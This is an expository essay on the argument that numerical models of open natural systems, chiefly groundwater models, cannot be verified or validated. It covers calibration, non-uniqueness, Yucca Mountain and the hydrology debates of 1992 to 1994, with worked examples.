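# The argument that numerical models of open natural systems cannot be verified or validated

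## What the argument claims and where it came from

A numerical model of a natural system is a computer program that solves equations for one particular place, such as an aquifer or an ocean basin, using numbers that describe it. Governments use such models to forecast how the climate will respond to carbon dioxide, or whether groundwater will carry radioactive material away from a burial site. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can show such a model to be true or establish that it represents the real system correctly. They held that scientists can only collect observations that agree with the model's output, and that this agreement makes the model more credible but cannot prove it true. They took their examples from hydrology and geochemistry but called the principles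 generic, and added that the same was no doubt true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural systems are open. What an aquifer does can depend on things that the model leaves out or that the modeler has only estimated, and people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as pure mathematics.
2. Model results are non-unique. Different models, or one model with different numbers in it, can produce the same output, so the data do not single out the right one.
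3. Agreement with data does not prove a model. A false model can also give correct predictions, so it is a fallacy to infer from a correct prediction that the model is true.
4. A good fit to the past does not guarantee a good fit to the future. Errors too small to notice over the period of record can grow over a longer one, and the system itself can change.
5. Therefore scientists can confirm a model, always partially, but they can neither verify it (show that it is true) nor validate it (show that it represents the real system).

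Openness, non-uniqueness and the logic of confirmation all bear on whether a model is true. The premise about past and future fit concerns reliability, and it needs evidence from models used in practice. Oreskes and colleagues connect the two by saying that a demonstration of truth would imply a model's "reliability as a basis for decision-making". That seems right, but a model could be false in many details and still be reliable enough for one decision. Much of the later dispute with working hydrologists is about this difference between truth and reliability.

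The three authors accept that, by the same reasoning, no one can verify any scientific hypothesis. They single out numerical models because these are unusually complex hypotheses and because officials rely on them for controversial decisions.

### How a groundwater model works

The argument developed from work on groundwater, and its premises are easier to judge using a groundwater model as an example. An aquifer is a body of rock or sediment that holds water and lets it flow through. Hydrologists can observe the hydraulic head in an aquifer, which is roughly the height to which water rises in a well. Water flows from places with high head to those with low head.

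Two rules do most of the work. One is mass balance: water that enters a block of ground and does not leave again must go into storage there. The other is Darcy's law, which gives the rate of flow between two points:

Q = K × A × (h₁ − h₂) / L

Here Q is the volume of water that flows per day, A is the area through which it flows, h₁ and h₂ are the heads at the two points, and L is the distance between them. K is the hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water passes through the ground. If a bed of sand has a conductivity of 10 metres a day and a cross-section of 1,000 square metres, and the head drops by 1 metre over 100 metres, then 100 cubic metres of water pass through it each day. With the same head drop, a bed of clay with the same shape and a conductivity ten thousand times lower passes 10 litres a day.

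Real aquifers have irregular layers, rivers and pumping wells, and for most of them no exact formula for the head exists. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, treat this as typical of numerical models: the equations are too complex to solve exactly, so a computer solves them approximately. For groundwater the modeler cuts the ground into a grid of blocks. In MODFLOW, the widely used program of the US Geological Survey, or USGS, each block inside the grid has six neighbours, one across each face. The program applies Darcy's law to every face and then balances the block's account:

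sum of all inflows = S × V × Δh / Δt

Outflows and pumping count as negative inflows. V is the volume of the block, Δh is the change in head over a time step Δt, and S is the specific storage, the amount of water that a unit volume of ground takes in when the head rises by one unit. Each block's equation contains the heads of its neighbours, so the computer has to solve all the equations together at each time step.

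A general program becomes a model of one place when the modeler supplies the parameters, such as conductivity and storage for every block, and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges. For instance, a river may hold the head at its own level, and a wall of granite lets no water through. According to a USGS fact sheet, MODFLOW users can also add faults, springs, reservoirs, rainfall and irrigation. The modeler bases all these choices on a conceptual model, a picture of which layers and processes matter. Bokulich and Oreskes distinguish whether this picture is adequate from whether the chosen equations capture it.

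The doubts are mostly about the parameters, not Darcy's law. A review for the National Academies rated the physics of flow through fully saturated rock as well understood, both in theory and in experiment. But a grid can have thousands of blocks, and a field crew can measure conductivity in only a few places. The modeler usually knows the heads best and the conductivities worst, though the program computes the heads from the conductivities. Working back from observed effects, such as heads, to unknown causes, such as conductivities, is called an inverse problem.

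Modelers address it by calibration. They run the model with the best estimates that measurements allow, compare the computed heads with the observed ones, adjust the parameters and run it again. According to *Introduction to Groundwater Modeling*, they usually allow larger adjustments to parameters whose values are less certain, and stop once the model reproduces the historical record to an accuracy they chose beforehand. Predicting where radioactive material will go requires a model of solute transport, the movement of dissolved substances. According to the review *Groundwater flow and transport modeling*, modelers generally have enough data to calibrate a flow model, but for solute transport the shortage of data limits calibration and leaves doubt even about which processes are at work.

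### Nuclear waste, a court case and the official definitions

Yucca Mountain in Nevada made the argument urgent. The Department of Energy identified it in February 1983 as one of nine potentially acceptable sites for a deep repository for spent nuclear fuel and high-level waste, according to the department's *Environmental Assessment, Yucca Mountain Site, Nevada Research and Development Area, Nevada*. US law later designated it for detailed study as the candidate for the country's first such repository, and the department wrote a study plan of nine volumes and more than 6,000 pages. The department needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build there, and in the early 1990s the models were expected to inform that decision. Licensing work has since been dormant for years, as NRC staff note in a report meant to preserve what they had learned.

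No experiment could have replaced these models at the scales involved. *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment* (Davis, Olague and Goodrich, 1991), a Sandia National Laboratories report for the NRC, put the area of regulatory concern at more than 100 square kilometres and the time scale at 10,000 to 100,000 years. The NRC's licensing rules required the applicant to support its predictive models with a suitable mix of field tests, laboratory tests, monitoring data and studies of natural analogues, which are places where comparable processes have already run for a very long time.

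The Sandia report also cited a legal precedent, *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reviewed the sulfur dioxide limits for two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie, near Cleveland. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first used a model named Urban RAM to set a limit of 1.43 pounds per million BTUs of heat for one of them, the Eastlake plant. After the utility company produced air measurements showing that Urban RAM overpredicted the pollution, the agency switched to another model, CRSTER, and raised the Eastlake limit to 5.65 pounds. It had tested CRSTER at four other plants, where the model was "generally accurate within a factor of 2" by the agency's own account and tended to underpredict the highest daily concentrations. It had never compared CRSTER's output with measurements at the Cleveland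 plants, although everyone seemed to agree that the lake mattered. The judges found the agency's reliance on the model arbitrary and ordered the parties to propose a way to validate it on site. In a second opinion that August, the court stood by its ruling and sent the design of the tests back to the agency.

Oreskes and colleagues cite the case rather loosely in their first note. They say that the court held "the state" responsible for testing such models and that the government had made no effort to find out how reliable this one was. The losing party was the federal EPA, which had made some effort, but at the wrong places. These errors don't affect their follow-up question, which is what anyone may claim from such tests if the law requires them. The judges were optimistic about this. They took the four earlier studies to show that the agency could validate CRSTER at a particular site,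 by which they meant comparing it with about a year of local measurements.

The agencies that dealt with nuclear waste had defined validation more ambitiously. In a 1982 glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called a conceptual model and its computer code validated once someone had confirmed that they "provide a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system". The Department of Energy, in its 1986 assessment of Yucca Mountain, defined validation as a process for ensuring that a model or its code "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Davis and colleagues quote a similar definition that the NRC adopted in 1984, which requires assurance that the model is "a correct representation" of the process or system.

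The IAEA entry then gives the method, which is to compare calculations with field observations and experimental measurements. The 1994 argument is strongest against this pairing of definition and method, because the definition requires the model to get the actual processes right, while the method shows only that the output matches certain data. Oreskes and colleagues write that establishing that a model gets the processes right is "not even a theoretical possibility". They also fault the American definition for conflating the general code with the model of a site. A code with no site data, they point out, is a template and can't reflect the behaviour of any place.

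The regulators' own contractors partly agreed. Davis and colleagues stated in 1991 that models of a waste repository "can never be validated" because of the enormous scales of space and time involved, whereas Oreskes and colleagues appealed to logic in 1994. The contractors still used "validation" to mean gradually building confidence that a model is adequate for a regulatory decision. Oreskes and colleagues found that this made the contractors' goals almost incomprehensible. The complaint is a little harsh, since the contractors said plainly what they meant, but a member of the public who hears that a repository model has passed validation is unlikely to guess that meaning.

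### From 1992 to 1994

The open dispute began in the journal *Advances in Water Resources*, which devoted its 1992 volume to verification and validation. Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft, hydrologists at the USGS, argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) that a groundwater model embodies a scientific hypothesis, so scientists can test and refute it but never prove it. They supported this philosophical argument with case studies, using models of the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, bedded salt in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California to show that calibration yields no unique answer. They still thought models were valuable, but they wanted the profession to drop the terms "validation" and "verification".

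The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied in the same volume that testing a model on data not used to build it was worthwhile even if it could not provide certainty. Part of the problem was that the two sides had not agreed on what validation meant. Konikow and Bredehoeft took it to be a process that can guarantee a correct representation of the physical world. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, objects that "correct" is as vague as "valid", and that de Marsily and his colleagues offered no clear definition either.

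In February 1993 the USGS instructed its staff, in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), to adopt the terms that Konikow and Bredehoeft preferred. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) also argued their case in *Ground-water models*, published in the journal *Ground Water*. They openly sided with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can only refute a theory. They wrote that no matter how many caveats modelers attach, a "validated" model has for a lay audience an "aura of correctness" that few modelers would claim for their work.

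The *Science* paper began as a contribution to a session on hydrological and geochemical modeling at the American Geophysical Union in May 1993, and it appeared on 4 February 1994. Naomi Oreskes held posts in both earth sciences and history at Dartmouth College, Kenneth Belitz was in earth sciences there, and Kristin Shrader-Frechette was a philosopher at the University of South Florida. They thanked Bredehoeft for stimulating their thinking and Konikow for comments on the manuscript, so their paper is hardly independent of Konikow and Bredehoeft's. It extends the claim from groundwater to the earth sciences in general and relies less on Popper. Oreskes and colleagues observe that scientists routinely modify a model when its predictions fail, and that it may be hard to tell which part was at fault, so refutation is less straightforward than in Popper's simple account. In place of "validated"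 they propose grading a model's performance from excellent to poor, and they see the main use of models as guiding further study.

### Three senses of "verification"

Some of the disagreement arises because different fields use "verification" to mean different things. Code verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. The IAEA glossary of 1982 reserves the unqualified word "verification" for this check, and suggests comparing codes with one another or with analytical solutions, the exact formulas that exist for simple cases. Engineers use the word in much the same way. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, defines it as determining that a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematics. Oreskes and colleagues regard such checks as a critical step in writing a program but would rather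 call them benchmarking. They point out that a match between two calculations implies nothing about the actual ground, and that people build numerical models precisely for cases where no exact formula exists.

Formal verification, a term from computer science, is a mathematical proof that a program or other system meets a stated specification within a given mathematical model. In their 1994 paper, Oreskes and colleagues grant that a model's algorithms may be verifiable in this sense, since an algorithm can be a closed system of symbols with fixed meanings. They also mention the bitter dispute that followed when the philosopher James Fetzer attacked the idea of program verification in 1988. They were struck that the demand for proofs had arisen at least partly from the same pressure as in their own field: people wanted assurance about programs on which public safety depended, such as those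 that guide missiles.

In 1994, Oreskes and her colleagues used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true of the natural system, which they argued is impossible. Checking the code doesn't show this, since a groundwater program could pass every check and use only formally proven algorithms while the modeler's map of conductivity was wrong across the whole valley. Groundwater textbooks had also confused the term by using it for a second round of calibration, in which the modeler compares the output with data held back from the first.

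## Why a model of an open system cannot be proved true

Oreskes and colleagues explain openness with an everyday example. A woman says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and work on a paper. It rains, but a friend who comes to check finds the house empty and concludes that her statement was false. The friend later learns that she went out because her mother had died. Oreskes and colleagues call the statement "not false, but incomplete" because it did not allow for such an event, and they say the test failed because the system was not closed. They add in a note that she had left unspoken a *ceteris paribus* clause, a condition that other things are equal.

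A groundwater forecast can fail in the same way. Suppose a hydrologist predicts that the head in a well will fall by 2 metres if the town pumps at a given rate. The town pumps at that rate, but the head falls by 5 metres because a farmer has drilled a new well next door. The hydrologist had assumed, without saying so, that nobody would do this.

The three authors call a system closed if its components are all "established independently and are known to be correct". They think only formal structures, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, clearly qualify, because people fix the meanings of the symbols in advance and no measurement is involved. Oreskes gives a simple case in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, a later chapter she wrote alone. If 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 − 2 = 2, and we can be sure of it because we defined the terms that way and nothing else is relevant. It is less certain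 that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. This is true on a flat surface, but on a globe the shortest path is an arc of a great circle, so the answer depends on an assumption about the surface.

The 1994 paper links such proofs to what the philosopher A. J. Ayer called analytic statements, which are true "solely in virtue of the meaning of [their] constituent symbols". No experience can confirm or refute them. In a groundwater model, the algebra that turns the block equations into heads is analytic, but someone has to measure whether a particular block of sand has a conductivity of 10 metres a day. Ayer also held that analytic statements "do not make any assertion about the empirical world", so people can prove the algebra for the same reason that it gives them no information about a valley.

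(The authors remark in another note that Gödel questioned verification even in closed systems. This is loose. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, which takes nothing away from the proofs mathematicians do have.)

### Where a groundwater model stays open

The most obvious gap is in the parameters. At the Mirror Lake site in New Hampshire, the USGS drilled 13 wells into fractured bedrock within an area of 120 by 80 metres. Hsieh and Shapiro report in *Hydraulic Characteristics of Fractured Bedrock Underlying the FSE Well Field* that each well crossed 20 to 60 fractures in the upper 60 metres of rock, but that only one to three of them readily transmitted water. A modeler has to represent those few fractures correctly but cannot see them between the wells. Drilling more wells helps only up to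 a point. Oreskes and colleagues note that knowing an aquifer perfectly would require mining it out, and that closely spaced holes may change the properties they are drilled to measure.

Averaging loses information too. Darcy's law treats the ground as a continuous material and gives a flow averaged over many pores. In the earlier example of a bed of sand, 100 cubic metres of water a day pass through 1,000 square metres, which gives a "Darcy velocity" of 0.1 metres a day. But the water moves only through the gaps between the grains. If these make up a quarter of the volume, the water advances at 0.4 metres a day on average, and some of it moves much faster. The average is enough for questions about water supply, but the fast paths greatly affect when a pollutant will reach a well.

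Hydrologists have studied this in the Macrodispersion Experiment (MADE) at Columbus Air Force Base in Mississippi. The review *Lessons learned from 25 years of research at the MADE site* (2010) concludes that connected networks of small, fast flow paths and barriers mainly control how dissolved substances move there. Zech, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *A field evidence model*, describe horizontal layers at the site whose conductivities differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and say that a single average value fails to predict transport in such variable ground. But their own results suggest that the lost detail can matter less than this implies. They divided the aquifer into two zones, scattered blocks of contrasting conductivity through them at random, and reproduced the spread of the tracer in the first MADE experiment without calibration. They designed the method for sites with only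 a few well logs, although MADE has far more, since Bohling, Liu and colleagues (2012) added 58 conductivity profiles to the 67 that earlier crews had collected. Zech and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the real arrangement of the layers, so their model can be wrong about nearly every cubic metre of ground and still describe the plume well.

Then there is the problem of scale. A field test may sample a few metres of rock, or less, while a grid block can be hundreds of metres wide, and conductivities do not simply average. Take two layers of equal thickness, one of sand at 10 metres a day and one of clay at 0.001:

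Flow along the layers: K = (10 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 5 metres a day

Flow across the layers: K = 2 / (1/10 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.002 metres a day

The materials and their proportions are the same, but the answers differ by a factor of 2,500. Nobody can work out the right value for the block from samples of sand and clay without knowing how the layers lie.

Oreskes and colleagues called the relation between small measurements and large blocks "always uncertain and generally unknown", and later field studies support the claim of uncertainty. *Scale Dependency of Hydraulic Conductivity Measurements* reports that conductivity in a carbonate aquifer rose with the radius of the test until the radius reached between 20 and 220 metres, then stayed constant. *Interpretation of hydraulic conductivity in a fractured-rock aquifer* (2015) compares tests on short stretches of borehole in crystalline rock near Bethesda,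 Maryland, with a three-day pumping test, the seepage into a kilometre of subway tunnel and a model of a whole watershed. Conductivity differed by up to five orders of magnitude among most of the fractures, yet the estimates for increasingly large volumes of rock stayed within about a factor of three. The paper also reports that studies elsewhere found conductivity can rise, fall or hold steady as the scale grows, so the Bethesda result cannot be assumed to hold at other sites.

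To calculate what groundwater will dissolve or deposit, geochemists commonly assume that the minerals in the rock have reached equilibrium with the water, so that dissolving and precipitating balance. They often lack data on reaction rates, so they treat the rates as unimportant, although many rocks show signs of disequilibrium. They may also treat a mineral of mixed composition as if it were one of its pure forms, even when they know this is somewhat wrong. Oreskes and colleagues reject the possible objection that this is just bad modeling, because data are never complete, every modeler has to infer something, and nobody can be certain beforehand which inferences are good.

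Even the measurements contain inferences. An instrument that analyses a mineral produces a signal, which the analyst converts into a composition by correcting for interference between elements and for the surrounding material. The average temperature of the Earth, another of the authors' examples, is the result of a long chain of such steps. *Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences* starts from the premise that the data used to drive and test models in field sciences are uncertain in ways that the usual statistics of random error represent poorly.

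Philosophers call all these extra assumptions and inputs auxiliary hypotheses. They are whatever a scientist has to add to a theory to get a prediction that someone can test. Oreskes illustrates them with Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth circles the Sun implied that the stars should seem to shift over the year. Astronomers looked for the shift and found none, and many rejected the theory. But the test had relied on two auxiliary hypotheses, that the stars were fairly near and that the instruments were good enough to detect the shift, and both were false. (That a failed prediction does not identify the faulty assumption is called the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.)

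Oreskes thinks that trying to close the gaps by adding more to a model partly defeats itself, because a more realistic model can be harder to check. She calls this the complexity paradox. Each added process brings new parameters, and each parameter adds uncertainty about how well it represents the real system and how accurately it has been measured. She cites a 1973 analysis by O'Neill of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. As the number of variables grew, the bias due to any one of them shrank, but the measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became more uncertain.

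### Checking a program against exact formulas

The model's code can be tested exactly in some simple cases. For example, hydrologists have a formula for the fall in hydraulic head caused by a single well pumping steadily from a uniform layer without edges, and a programmer can compare the code's results with it. A mismatch probably means there is an error in the code, but agreement is evidence only about the code, because both calculations start from the same equations. If those equations left out a process that mattered at a real site, the formula and the program would both be wrong there.

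Oreskes and colleagues prefer to call such checks benchmarking, and they like the name's suggestion of "an accepted standard whose absolute value can never be known". The name recalls the bench mark, a fixed point from which surveyors have agreed to measure heights. The comparison is imperfect, because the value of an exact formula is known as well as anything can be, though nobody knows how closely the formula describes the ground.

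The argument includes the further claim that once modelers take a program beyond the range of the exact formulas, the code is no longer verified. Programmers can do more than this implies. Jebeile and Ardourel, in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, describe the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester starts from the answer. For a groundwater program, she could invent a complicated pattern of heads, work out what pumping and recharge would produce it, feed these to the program and check whether it reproduces the invented heads. This tests parts of the code that no textbook formula reaches. Some programs also use methods that are proven to converge. By the Lax theorem, the results of a method for linear equations approach the exact solution as the grid gets finer if the method is consistent (the error of a single step vanishes as the grid and the time steps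 shrink) and stable (the computed values stay within a fixed bound).

Jebeile and Ardourel also report a case of formal verification in the earth sciences. The US Army Corps of Engineers studies hurricane storm surges with an ocean model named ADCIRC, which divides land and sea floor into a mesh of triangles. Baugh and Altuntas (2018) described the mesh in the language of Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated rule. One rule was that no two parts of the mesh may be connected only at a single point. Alloy found no violation within the chosen size. This is a proof about meshes, and Jebeile and Ardourel are clear that scientists still have to compare a formally verified model with data. The mathematicians Babuška and Oden (2006) similarly write in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that people can check codes and numerical solutions with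 a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

### Does the logic require a closed system?

The rule of *modus ponens* allows anyone who accepts "p" and "if p, then q" to conclude "q", whatever the subject. Oreskes and colleagues are therefore wrong that, when "p" entails "q", the truth of "p" guarantees the truth of "q" if and only if the system is closed. They say this follows directly from the laws of symbolic logic, but in standard logic new facts can't undo an entailment. If "p" entails "q", then "p" together with anything else still entails "q". In their example, someone who said they would stay home if it rained goes out in the rain because of a death in the family, which shows that rain never entailed staying home.

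The phrase "not false, but incomplete" obscures this because it doesn't distinguish between two things the speaker might have meant. Her sentence was true as a report of what she intended, despite her absence, but false as a forecast of where she would be. People who rely on a groundwater model want a forecast.

The premise is easy to repair. Let "c" stand for the condition that nothing unlisted interferes. Then:

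p and c together entail q

In the rain example, "p" is the rain and "q" is the speaker at her desk. For an aquifer, "p" is the equations with their parameters and boundary conditions, "c" says that nothing left out makes a difference, and "q" is the predicted heads. "q" follows from "p" and "c" by deduction, and programmers can check that step rigorously, but nobody can prove that "p" and "c" are true of the actual aquifer. The openness of the system is therefore a reason to doubt the assumptions, not the deduction. This claim is more modest than the one in the 1994 paper, but it supports the same conclusion.

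Philosophers of science have argued for decades about conditions like "c". Carl Hempel called them provisos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes his definition: "no effective factors are present other than those explicitly taken into account". In one of its examples, a thread carrying more weight than it can bear will break, unless a magnet holds the weight up. Adding "and there is no magnet" is not enough, because everything else that might keep the thread from breaking must also be excluded. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, uses the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature. The law fails if someone hammers on the bar or has encased four of its sides in something rigid. Even hammering is not always an exception, since soft hammering on a frictionless surface would only push the bar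 along.

Lange drew a dilemma from such cases. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, explain it with the economic law that prices rise when demand rises and supply does not. If economists try to list the exceptions, such as natural disasters or an outbreak of irrationality, the list never ends, and the law as stated is probably false. If they write "provided nothing relevant interferes", the law seems to mean only that it holds except when it doesn't.

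The repaired premise would be just as empty if "c" meant "nothing happens that would make the prediction wrong". A modeler can avoid this by making a definite claim, such as that nobody will pump more than 1,000 cubic metres a day from unlisted wells, or that everything left out will shift the heads by less than half a metre. Such claims can be false, and people can collect evidence about them. It also helps that a groundwater forecast is about one place over a stated period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a proviso that scientists add as an extra premise when they apply or test a theory from one that is part of the law itself. Hydrologists need only the extra premise. They can leave Darcy's law as it is and ask whether anything else is affecting the heads in the valley they are modeling.

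### Exchange of matter, or lack of knowledge

"Open system" has an older meaning in physics, where it describes a system that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. Aquifers are open in this sense because rain soaks into them and rivers drain them. This exchange does not by itself prevent anyone from verifying a model of an aquifer. Modelers include rain and rivers as boundary conditions, and the exchange would cause no problem if they knew the flows exactly.

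A system can be open in one of these two senses without being open in the other. If a steel cylinder is filled with sand and water and welded shut, no matter gets in or out, but an engineer who doesn't know how the sand settled can't say how fast water would move through it. The Sun gives off energy and the Earth absorbs some of it, yet astronomers predict eclipses to the minute. Oreskes attributes their success to what they know, since an eclipse involves three bodies and a few fixed quantities, and people have recorded the repeating motions for millennia.

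The argument therefore depends on missing knowledge. The list in the 1994 paper fits this reading, because poorly known parameters, averaging, changes of scale, assumed equilibrium and inferences in the data are all limits on what people know or represent. The exchange of matter contributes indirectly, because it allows more events that the modeler did not foresee, such as a drought or the farmer's new well, to affect the system from outside.

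On this reading, openness comes in degrees. Oreskes makes this point when she writes that to call a model open is not to call it bad, and that people can be fairly confident that the color of her bedroom is irrelevant to predators and prey in the Serengeti. A model that is never closed can't be proved true, but how much anyone should trust it depends on how large its gaps are.

### Systems that people build

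If the problem is lack of knowledge, it should be smaller for systems that people have designed and isolated themselves, and to a large extent it is. Engineers choose the materials, shield the parts, and test many copies under controlled conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that researchers running a randomized experiment can even detect the effect of a change without knowing what else is relevant. They split a sample at random and change one thing in one half, and chance spreads the other factors over both halves. Nobody can do this with Yucca Mountain, because there is only one Yucca Mountain and the method needs a sample to split.

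Condition "c" still applies. Oreskes uses the standard example of a closed system, a card game in which everyone knows how many cards are in the deck and what they are. The odds are exact provided that nobody cheats, and that depends on the players.

Software is closer to a closed system than anything hydrologists study. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, the automatic tool Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, a program of 132,000 lines, contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero. The proof applies to the program as written in C. To conclude that the aircraft will respond correctly, an engineer also has to assume that the processor executes C in the way the proof requires and that the sensor readings are approximately correct, both of which she knows from testing.

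The same two philosophers describe the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its software had tried to convert a number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most the 16-bit format can hold. A programmer could have proved that the conversion works for numbers up to that limit, but whether the number stayed within it depended on how the rocket flew.

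## How different models fit the same data

Modelers use calibration to estimate the parameters that nobody could measure, but usually several sets of values reproduce the observed hydraulic heads. Philosophers call this non-uniqueness underdetermination. Oreskes and colleagues find it ironic that a good match with the data leaves the modeler with "a worse dilemma" than a bad one, since a bad match at least shows that something is wrong.

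### Two aquifers with the same heads

In a simple example, a strip of sand runs from a granite ridge to a river 10 kilometres away, and x is the distance from the ridge. No water crosses the granite at x = 0, and the river holds the head at zero at x = L = 10 km. Rain soaks in evenly along the strip at a rate R, the recharge. The strip's transmissivity, T, is its conductivity multiplied by its thickness, and is the same everywhere.

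If the heads are steady, all the rain that soaks in between the ridge and a point x has to flow past that point. For each metre of river frontage, the flow is

q(x) = R x

By Darcy's law, the same flow equals the transmissivity times the downward slope of the head:

q(x) = −T dh/dx

Setting the two equal and integrating back from the river gives

h(x) = R (L² − x²) / (2T)

R and T appear only as the ratio R/T, so the heads can determine the ratio but not R or T separately. In the table below, model B has a tenth of model A's recharge and transmissivity. The travel times assume that the sand is 50 metres thick and that a quarter of its volume is pore space.

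| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 100 mm a year | 10 mm a year |
| Transmissivity | 1,000 m² a day | 100 m² a day |
| Head at the ridge | 13.7 m | 13.7 m |
| Head halfway to the river | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Outflow per kilometre of river | 2,740 m³ a day | 274 m³ a day |
| Travel time from halfway to the river | 87 years | 870 years |

The two models give the same head at every point, so drilling more wells would not help anyone choose between them. But if a tank leaks halfway along the strip, the pollution reaches the river within a lifetime in model A and takes more than eight centuries in model B.

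A hydrologist can decide between the two models with one measurement of flow. In model A, about 32 litres a second flow into each kilometre of river, and in model B about 3, so even a measurement that was off by half would be enough. She can then calculate the recharge from the outflow, and use the recharge and the heads to calculate the transmissivity.

Watching the heads change over time may not be enough. When they vary, they obey

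C ∂h/∂t = T ∂²h/∂x² + R

where C is the amount of water that goes into storage under each square metre of land when the head rises by a metre. If a modeler divides C, T and R all by ten, every term shrinks by the same factor and the same heads still solve the equation at every moment. To break the tie she needs something other than a head, such as a measured flow, a pumping test at a known rate, or an independent value for one of the three parameters.

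Yeh, Mao and colleagues (2015), in *Uniqueness, scale, and resolution issues in groundwater model parameter identification*, found the same pattern in simulated aquifers with known properties. When they specified only heads at the boundary, infinitely many pairs of conductivity and specific storage with the same ratio reproduced the observations. Specifying the flow into one end instead let them identify the true pair from two observed heads. They conclude that non-unique answers come from missing information, not from the inverse problem itself.

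That is right, but they require an enormous amount of information. For uneven ground, they say, the modeler needs every flow across the boundary, every source and sink, and the heads everywhere at three or more times. With all this they recovered 200 pairs of conductivity and storage values in a simulated aquifer, but no field crew could collect as much for a real one. Small errors also matter. In one test, rounding the heads to a tenth of a millimetre made the storage values inaccurate, even though the program already had the correct conductivities.

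Hunt, Fienen and White (2020) ran a more realistic test in *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years*. They rebuilt a 1988 exercise in which graduate students had calibrated models of an invented aquifer and then forecast the heads in pumping wells after a change to a river. The students' better-calibrated models had not given better forecasts. Hunt and his colleagues found that more than one solution fit the heads alone. After they added a single flow observation, modern calibration methods overcame all the problems reported in 1988, but the best-fitting model still did not make the best forecasts because its parameters had been fitted too closely to the data.

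Modelers still often rely on heads. In *Estimation of groundwater storage loss using surface–subsurface hydrologic modeling*, the modelers calculated flows across the edge of the watershed from assumed heads there and did not calibrate those flows explicitly. In *Integrated assessment of irrigation canal lining and covering impacts on groundwater dynamics*, the modelers checked their model of the central Nile Delta against heads in 40 observation wells. Either model may be accurate, but a good match to heads is weak evidence about how much water is moving.

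### Errors that cancel

Suppose that model A is correct and a modeler underestimates the recharge by a factor of ten. When she calibrates the transmissivity to the heads, she gets a value that is also ten times too low. The result is model B, which fits the heads perfectly. Oreskes and colleagues point out that errors in two auxiliary hypotheses can cancel in this way, and that often nobody can tell.

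Later changes in the aquifer may or may not reveal the errors. Suppose 500 millimetres of rain fall each year and a fifth of it soaks in, but the modeler assumes a fiftieth. If a long drought halves the rainfall, recharge halves both in the ground and in her model, and both sets of heads settle at half their old values. The faulty model thus passes what looks like a severe test. If farmers then start to irrigate and add 10 millimetres a year to the recharge, the head at the ridge rises by 1.4 metres, while the model predicts a rise of 13.7. The errors cancelled only as long as the true and assumed recharge changed in proportion.

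### Where the Dakota Aquifer's water comes from

Models A and B have the same structure and differ only in their numbers. Hydrologists can also disagree about which layers supply the water, as they did for decades over the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, one of the three cases behind Konikow and Bredehoeft's 1992 argument. *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer* (Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly, 1983) gives the fullest account of the aquifer.

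The aquifer is a sandstone under thick beds of shale. Its layers reach the surface around the Black Hills in the west, at 900 to 1,200 metres above sea level, and again in the far east of the state, at about 300 metres. Early wells flowed without pumps. By 1912 their recorded discharge had reached 370 million gallons (about 1.4 million cubic metres) a day. Ten years later it was less than a quarter of that.

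Geologists proposed several sources for all this water. Around 1900, N. H. Darton argued that it entered the sandstone in the Black Hills and travelled underground for hundreds of miles, with some leaking through the shale. In 1928, one geologist proposed that the weight of the sediments above had squeezed the sandstone and put the water under pressure, and another proposed that the sandstone released stored water as the pressure fell. In 1968, a fourth suggested that most of the water came up from limestone underneath.

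Bredehoeft and colleagues built four models of increasing detail. The simplest had one aquifer under one uniform layer of shale. When they gave the shale a conductivity of about 5 centimetres a year, too much water leaked out and the computed heads were much lower than those Darton had mapped. With a conductivity a hundred times lower, the computed heads matched Darton's surprisingly well.

They then simulated the effect of the wells. If the shale let water through but released none from storage, the simulated heads fell much too far, even when they gave the sandstone a large storage capacity. They could match the observed heads only by letting the shale release stored water. They concluded that most of the water released from storage since drilling began had come from the shale, and that before drilling most of the flow into and out of the sandstone had been leakage.

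*Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer* (2020) reports a later estimate that, up to 1980, about 76 percent of the water from the wells came from storage in the shale and other confining layers, 2 percent came from storage in the aquifer, and the rest came from increased inflow or reduced outflow elsewhere. This estimate uses the storage value that Bredehoeft and colleagues had obtained by calibration, so it is not an independent check.

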